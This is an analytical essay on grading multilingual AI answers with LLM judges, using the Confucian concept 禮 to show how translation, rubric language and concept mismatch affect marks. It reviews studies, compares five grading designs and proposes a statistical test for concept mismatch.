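Switching the reasoning from English to Chinese lowers the rate by 8 points for English stories and 6 for Chinese ones, an average of 7. Switching the stories from English to Chinese lowers it by 3 points when the reasoning is in English and 1 when it is in Chinese, an average of 2. A test that compared only all-English with all-Chinese runs would find a 9-point drop but couldn't separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the story language.

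For the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the rate by an average of 7.16 points, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.46. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same, at 6.88 and 3.34. Most models were more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. The pattern remained when the stories were translated with Google Translate instead of a language model.

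The factor of two applies only to averages. Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts changed, and on the Reddit dilemmas the story language and the reasoning language changed roughly the same number. On the Chinese dilemmas, the story language changed clearly more verdicts for four of the nine models. The changes caused by the story language must have cancelled out more often in the averages. Anyone who wants a single answer graded fairly therefore has as much reason to worry about the language the judge reads as about the language it reasons in.

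Other things also changed along with the reasoning language. The prompt told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have led it to play a role, and the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English. Some models, especially Chinese ones, often failed to reason in English about Chinese stories. Among the models that followed the instruction well, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2 to 1.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't produce Chinese reasoning, so the researchers left them out of this comparison.

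Li and colleagues then examined which moral concerns, such as care, loyalty or authority, were associated with harsher verdicts. The order of importance was similar across the four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. They conclude that the models applied the same priorities more leniently. This is reassuring about broad priorities but gives little evidence about a concept as specific as *li*. Even their "authority" category was too coarse, because it combined respect for parents (*xiào*, 孝) with loyalty to institutions (*zhōng*, 忠), which Confucian ethics treats separately. Splitting the category in two improved their predictions.

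### Different verdicts, similar reasons

Writing in another language may not lead a model to use that language's moral traditions. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The 2026 version of the study covers 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, the models matched those judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi.

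The models' stated reasons varied less across languages than their judgments did. Farid and colleagues took the explanations written by one model, Qwen3.5 27B, and had a Llama model sort them into ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism was the most common framework in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. They infer that the language changes a model's judgments without giving it the moral ideas of the community that speaks it.

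The inference depends heavily on the ten categories. If none of them suits an explanation based on 禮, the Llama model has to put it under the nearest one, and a real difference between Chinese and English reasoning disappears from the results. An expert checked 40 of the classifications, but only in English and Hindi. The models also reasoned in the same language as the dilemma, so this study, unlike that of Li and colleagues, can't separate the effect of the dilemma's language from that of the reasoning language.

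Farid and colleagues also searched a model's training data for phrases from its answers. About 89% of the matching web sources for its Chinese answers were in Chinese. This doesn't show that the answers drew on Chinese ethics, since a search for exact Chinese phrases will find Chinese documents.

### Judging in English or in the language of the answer

The experiments on moral verdicts didn't involve grading another model's work. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained judges for that purpose, using examples in 72 languages, and compared three ways of running them:

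- instructions, rubric and reasoning all in English
- instructions and rubric in the language of the answer, with reasoning in English
- everything in the language of the answer

Using English throughout gave the best benchmark scores, and translating only the instructions and rubric gave scores almost as high. Using the other language throughout gave the lowest scores but improved the most with training. Trained judges using the other language throughout scored higher than untrained judges using English.

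Native speakers' ratings were less favourable to English. Twenty people rated samples of the largest judge's reasoning in twelve languages for factual correctness and for logic, on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Language of the answer | Correctness, reasoning in that language | Correctness, reasoning in English | Logic, reasoning in that language | Logic, reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
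| Albanian | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Japanese | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Javanese | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Anugraha and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may underrate judges that reason in other languages. The ratings are consistent with this, but each person rated only 15 samples of each kind, and with twenty raters for twelve languages, some languages had just one rater. Speakers may also prefer fluent reasoning in their own language even if it leads to a worse mark. The raters compared the first and third ways of running the judge, so the language of the rubric could also explain the difference. Testing whether the marks are better would require native speakers to grade the answers before seeing any reasoning.

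The researchers report that Chinese reasoning was often better on prompts about Chinese history or culture. In one example, the judge had to decide whether a violent story involving descendants of the last Ming and Qing emperors was offensive. When it reasoned in Chinese, it identified a possible ethnic bias in how the story treated these family lines, which it missed in English. Its English reasoning identified a slur against Japanese people that its Chinese reasoning didn't mention. The judge called the story offensive in both languages.

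A Korean example shows what can go wrong when a judge paraphrases in English. The text contained *ssangnyeon*, a vulgar insult for a woman. Its two syllables can also suggest "pair" and "year", and the judge's English reasoning included a guess, marked with a "maybe", that the word meant "two years". That meaning plainly didn't fit the text. A paraphrase of 禮 as "etiquette" is less likely to be marked as uncertain, because dictionaries support the translation and the sentence still makes sense.

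## Ways of designing the grading, and what each gives up

A developer who has to grade the Chinese answer about the daughter can't wait for researchers to learn how a judge's middle layers process 禮, but at least five grading designs are available now. A low mark should reflect only a worse answer, but it may still come from a wrong translation, a concept mismatch or a biased grader.

People who adapt psychological tests for other countries face a similar problem. *Translating Tests*, a set of practical guidelines, distinguishes three kinds of bias. *Construct bias* arises when two cultures don't share the quality a test measures, *item bias* often comes from a badly chosen word, and *method bias* comes from how someone administers the test. These correspond roughly to concept mismatch, translation error and grader bias, and a better translator can fix only the item bias.

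### Five designs for one answer

| Design | What it removes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Translate everything into English | Bias against Chinese text | A wrong translation or a concept mismatch |
| Translate, but keep *li* with a gloss | Mistranslation of the key term and part of the mismatch | A worse answer, if the gloss supplies what the answer left out |
| Grade in Chinese with a locally written rubric | Translation errors and most of the mismatch | A worse answer, if the rubric is lenient, or a judge that reads Chinese badly |
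| Grade in both languages and average | Some random error | Any of the four causes |
| Grade in both languages and report the disagreement | Nothing | Faults that lower or raise both marks equally |

Translating the answer into English before grading stops the judge from marking it down for being in Chinese, although the judge may mark it down for stilted English instead. But if the software translates *li* as "social convention", the judge reads a claim that convention will shape the daughter's feelings, and may find it poorly supported. A developer who sees only the English text and the mark will blame the answer's reasoning rather than the translation.

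Mehrabi and colleagues compared this design with one in which the judge reads the original text and follows English instructions. They used machine translations covering eleven languages, which people had also rated. Translating into English first lowered all four judges' agreement with the human ratings. For Gemma 3, the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.33. The loss may be smaller for philosophy, because these judges were grading translations, and translating a clumsy sentence into English can hide its clumsiness.

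With a gloss, the judge reads "practising *li* (禮, rites and proper conduct) shapes her feeling", so the key word is no longer translated as "etiquette". But a translator trying to help might write "rites that form a person's character", which is half of the answer's argument. A weak answer that only mentioned 禮 would then get credit for an explanation it never gave. A developer can prevent this by using the same short gloss for every answer. A gloss also doesn't fix any faults in the criteria.

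Mixing languages may also make a judge less stable. When Yin swapped the order of two responses, the winner changed, on average, in 12.1% of cases in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in a mixture of the two. A single glossed word probably has a smaller effect than text that switches languages throughout.

Grading in Chinese with a specialist's rubric avoids translation and lets the criteria mention 禮, but the marks are no longer comparable with those for English answers. Exam boards call this approach *parallel development*: separate teams write each language version to a common specification. The International Baccalaureate, which offers school exams in up to 75 languages, uses it for literature but adapts many other exams, such as those in science, from one language to another. *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments* (Badham, Oliveri and Sireci, 2025) quotes a description of parallel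 development as "a compromise between comparability and cultural authenticity". Few statistical methods can compare exams whose content differs.

The results of this design also depend on which model is the judge. In the experiment by Mehrabi and colleagues, putting the instructions and rubric into the language of the text raised the average mark Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. Three of the judges agreed slightly more with the human ratings than they did with English instructions, while Aya's correlation with those ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.22. The rubrics were translations, and native speakers had checked them in only some of the languages, so the experiment doesn't test what a local specialist would add.

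The last two designs grade the answer under both an English and a Chinese rubric. The answer earned 38% under the original English rubric and 75% after the criterion about sincere mourning changed. Suppose it also earns 75% under a Chinese rubric. Averaging that with the original 38% gives 56.5%, the same result as a mediocre answer that earned 56.5% under both rubrics. Reporting both marks shows the gap, but a developer who wants to rank models still has to decide which mark to use.

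Many gaps will be false alarms, because judges sometimes change their verdicts with the language when they shouldn't. Yin suggests a second judge could settle these cases. For an answer about 禮, the second judge should be a bilingual specialist, since another model may misread the word in the same way.

### When averaging helps

Averaging works well if each mark is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n marks has an error of

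σ / √n

If σ is 10 points, averaging two marks reduces the error to 7.1 points, and averaging four reduces it to 5. Voting helps for the same reason. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

None of this helps if the two rubrics measure different things. The English rubric gives marks for separating sincerity from convention, while the Chinese rubric gives them for explaining how the rites bear on grief. Grading the answer a hundred times under each would make the two scores, 38% and 75%, more precise, but their average of 56.5% still wouldn't measure how well the answer does either task.

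Voting can be worse because it discards the minority. Suppose a correct answer about 禮 is graded in five languages, and the usual translation of 禮 in four of them means "ceremony". The answer may lose four votes to one every time, and adding a sixth language with a similar word would make the wrong verdict look more secure. Voting across languages can fail even without such a mismatch, as it did in Fu and Lu's test on ambiguous pronouns.

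A developer could still give each tradition's criteria half the marks. Those weights are a choice about what to reward, so the developer would need to defend them, and they don't make the average a better estimate of a single quality. Averaging repeated runs within each language and then comparing the languages is safer for accuracy.

### A test for concept mismatch

To separate random error from a mismatch, a tester can combine two comparisons, one between rubrics and one between kinds of answer:

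1. Collect Chinese answers that depend on 禮, so that replacing it with one English word would change what follows from them.
2. Add control answers of similar length and quality that contain no such term. They could discuss whether a syllogism is valid, for example, since the Chinese word for "syllogism" (三段論) has a good English equivalent.
3. Have the same judge grade every answer several times with an English rubric and several times with a Chinese one.
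4. For each kind of answer, subtract the average English-rubric mark from the average Chinese-rubric mark.
5. Subtract the controls' difference from the difference for the answers about 禮.

With invented scores out of 100, the result might be:

| | English rubric | Chinese rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that depend on 禮 | 52 | 70 | 18 |
| Controls | 68 | 74 | 6 |

D = (70 − 52) − (74 − 68) = 12

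Random errors would raise and lower marks for both kinds of answer, so D would be close to zero in a large enough sample. A Chinese rubric that is easier to satisfy, or a judge that favours answers in the rubric's language, should raise both kinds by about the same amount. That accounts for the 6 points the subtraction removes. The remaining 12 points are specific to answers about 禮, as we would expect from a mismatch.

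The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the effect of changing the rubric has a standard deviation of 20 points across answers. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of D is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or 2.8 points, and a D of 12 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. With ten of each kind, the standard error is 8.9 points, and a D of 12 could easily arise by chance.

Exam researchers make a related comparison when they look for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when equally able groups do differently on the same question. One of their examples shows why a positive D isn't proof of a mismatch. Badham and colleagues report that "crescent moon" is harder in English than in French or Arabic because "crescent" is a rarer word in English, although the concept is the same in all three languages. A judge could also do badly on 禮 because it has seen few English discussions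 of the word, so some of the controls should contain terms that are equally rare but easy to translate.

The test can't show which rubric is right. The Chinese rubric might give marks to any answer that mentions 禮. To check, the tester can include poor answers that treat 禮 as etiquette. If the Chinese rubric raises their scores as much as those of good answers, it is rewarding the word itself. Specialists would also have to mark a sample blind.

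If a specialist wrote the Chinese rubric and an outsider wrote the English one, D reflects differences in expertise as well as language, so the tester should also translate each rubric into the other language and grade with the translation.

A D of zero doesn't rule out a mismatch either. Both rubrics may share a fault, as they would if the Chinese one were a faithful translation of a bad English one. D is also an average, so it could be zero because some answers about 禮 gain as much as others lose. For the same reason, it can't explain the mark for any single answer.

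### Choosing the language before consulting anyone

Developers often treat the grading language as a technical setting. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tests models on legal texts in several languages, with the judge's instructions in English "to maintain consistency and avoid introducing linguistic bias". This keeps uneven translation of the instructions from affecting the scores, but it doesn't make the grading neutral between languages. An English criterion that requires "the moral principle", for example, favors a Kantian answer over one about 禮.

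A developer who recognises this might adopt a pluralist scheme, in which Confucian, Buddhist, Heideggerian and African philosophers jointly decide how to grade. They have to meet in some language, probably English, and that choice affects which scholars the organisers invite, who speaks most easily and which proposals sound clear. It therefore influences what the group votes on. A philosopher can propose a criterion about "autonomy" in two words, while the Confucian specialist may need a paragraph about 禮 first.

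Letting the group choose its own language doesn't quite solve this, because the invitation must already be in some language, but the organisers can make the choice less important. PISA, an international test of school students, starts from both an English and a French version. Translators work from each, and a reviewer reconciles the results. Badham and colleagues recount that in one reading passage this procedure revealed irony that literal translations had lost. Translating a single version back into its source language would probably not have revealed it. *Simultaneous development* goes further by having a multilingual team write and adapt each question together from the start.

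Choosing a language early isn't necessarily unfair. If D stays near zero with good rubrics from each tradition, the choice probably makes little difference to the marks, but if D is large, the group should reconsider it. The organisers could therefore begin in English, provided any tradition can ask for this test.

### Certifying a grader in two traditions

Only someone who knows both traditions well can explain why an English and a Chinese mark differ. Suppose a candidate, Chen, claims to have that knowledge. An examiner who knows only one tradition can't check her understanding of the other, so an examiner trained only in English philosophy couldn't tell whether she understands 禮. A bilingual examiner could check both, but someone would then have to certify that examiner, and each certifier would need certifying in turn.

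Two separate groups of examiners can stop most of this regress. Confucian scholars test Chen's reading of the *Analects*, and English-speaking ethicists test her grasp of their arguments. Neither group can directly test how well she matches the two, but they can test her predictions of what Chinese specialists will conclude from a sentence about 禮 and what English readers will conclude from her translation. If she is right about both groups for fifty sentences, her record doesn't depend on another bilingual's judgment.

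Someone still has to decide who counts as a Confucian scholar, but every field has that difficulty, including philosophy in English. A more specific problem is that a correct prediction doesn't determine how serious a loss is. Chen may correctly predict that English readers will miss the connection between 禮 and family roles, while an equally reliable bilingual grader may think the argument doesn't need it. If MacIntyre is right that each language has its own standards for a good translation, no higher authority can settle their disagreement. It is better to use several such graders and report where they differ.

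Badham and Furlong, in *Summative assessments in a multilingual context*, describe an International Baccalaureate study of whether judges could directly compare literary essays in English and Spanish. The method had some benefits for setting common standards, but they concluded that construct and method bias may make it unsuitable for large-scale use. Comparing English and Chinese philosophy would probably be harder, since the literary essays at least shared a subject and a type of task.

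A model judge could take the same kind of test. Cooper and colleagues used their expert ratings to rank models as judges of philosophical arguments, and newer and larger models mostly did better. Those ratings cover only English arguments, so a model that scored well on them would still need a test on Chinese arguments rated by Chinese specialists, and then the test of predictions.

### The case for one common language

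Defenders of English grading can accept much of this and still argue that using one language is better overall. Their first argument is that separate rubrics don't put scores on a common scale, which makes the scores hard to compare. Even translated exams have this problem. Badham and colleagues explain that strict *equating*, which makes scores from two versions interchangeable, is impossible for translated tests because their content isn't truly the same. A shared English rubric at least keeps the criteria fixed.

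The work involved is another argument against requiring local rubrics. Matching the *MoReBench* rubrics in twelve languages would take about 276,000 criteria in total, and each language would need its own checks on the judge. Small traditions might not have enough specialists to write local rubrics, so requiring them could exclude traditions that a rough English rubric with a glossary could still include.

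The best experimental support for using English criteria comes from Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*. They trained LLM judges to grade answers in English, Spanish and Basque. The judges did better with English criteria than with translated ones. When tested with English criteria, judges trained on English criteria reached a correlation of 0.73 with the correct scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on translated criteria.

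However, GPT-4o wrote the test's criteria in English and composed answers to earn particular scores under them, and the researchers then translated the material. The English criteria were therefore correct by definition, and the test couldn't have detected a concept mismatch. On a second test, with 2,000 items and human scores, the language of the criteria made little difference to most of the correlations, and judges trained on English criteria made larger errors. The study is good evidence that translating a rubric can make a judge less accurate, but it doesn't show that an English rubric suits an argument about 禮.

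The philosophical case for a shared language is that it allows wider scrutiny and debate. Van Parijs, in *Tackling the Anglophones’ free ride*, argues that science and other work across borders need one common language, and that it will be English. In Robichaud's summary of his wider argument, a shared language would create a "global justificatory community", in which people across the world can ask one another for reasons. Grading needs something similar. If only Confucian specialists grade answers about 禮, an assumption they all share may go unquestioned. A utilitarian should be able to ask why the rites matter if they benefit nobody, and a Buddhist or a Kantian should be able to judge the reply. The dispute between Metz and Ramose shows that such a debate can work in English, even about a word from another language.

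This is a strong argument against letting each tradition grade its own work in private. But scrutiny depends on people speaking up. In Utrecht University's *Non-native English speakers face significant disadvantages in the humanities*, a researcher warns that academic "checks and balances" may fail if non-native speakers hold back or get no chance to contribute. *Considerations on English as a Global Lingua Franca* disputes Van Parijs's larger claims that English will inevitably become the world's common language and that justice across borders depends on having one.

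People can debate criteria in English while judges apply them in another language, so the argument from debate supports a common language for discussion more than for marking. The arguments from comparability and cost are strongest for items like the controls, where a change of language should make little difference. Van Parijs himself wants the people who gain from a common language to share its cost in proportion to their benefit. Developers who save money by grading in English could likewise be expected to pay for glossaries and specialists' reviews.

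### Proposals for multilingual philosophy

The best-known proposal is to keep English but make its use fairer. BIAP's *Barcelona Principles for a Globally Inclusive Philosophy*, published in 2021, asks philosophers to judge work without giving "undue weight" to its author's style, fluency or accent. The other four principles cover collecting statistics on submissions by non-native speakers and including them on editorial boards, in publications and conferences, and in education and hiring. More than 700 philosophers had signed by the end of 2021, and fifteen journals are listed as supporters. Masaharu Mizumoto, who ran the surveys on knowing how, was once on the team behind the principles.

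The principles don't require a journal to publish a paper that readers can't understand. A rubric could similarly ignore awkward English while still requiring an answer to explain 禮. But the principles concern people who write in English as a second language. A rule about style won't help an answer in perfect English that loses marks because the criteria don't cover what it says about 禮.

Some proposals go beyond style. Contesi, in *The Language of Contemporary Philosophy*, argues that the emphasis on style deprives analytic philosophy of perspectives from other languages and cultures. *The Rise of English as the Global Lingua Franca of Academic Philosophy* regards the spread of English as mostly a good thing, but recommends that journals publish work drawing attention to philosophy in other languages. It prefers this to simply appointing more non-native speakers to boards and committees.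 More such work would also give rubric writers, and the models that draft rubrics for them, better English sources on 禮.

Proposals for grading AI by tradition are at an earlier stage. The Stoic rubric from Khan and colleagues relied on an English encyclopedia entry, and Yin recommends bilingual rubrics but does not test them. A Confucian rubric could combine the two ideas, with specialists writing the criteria in Chinese and agreeing on an English version with glosses. Outside critics could challenge either version before a judge uses it.
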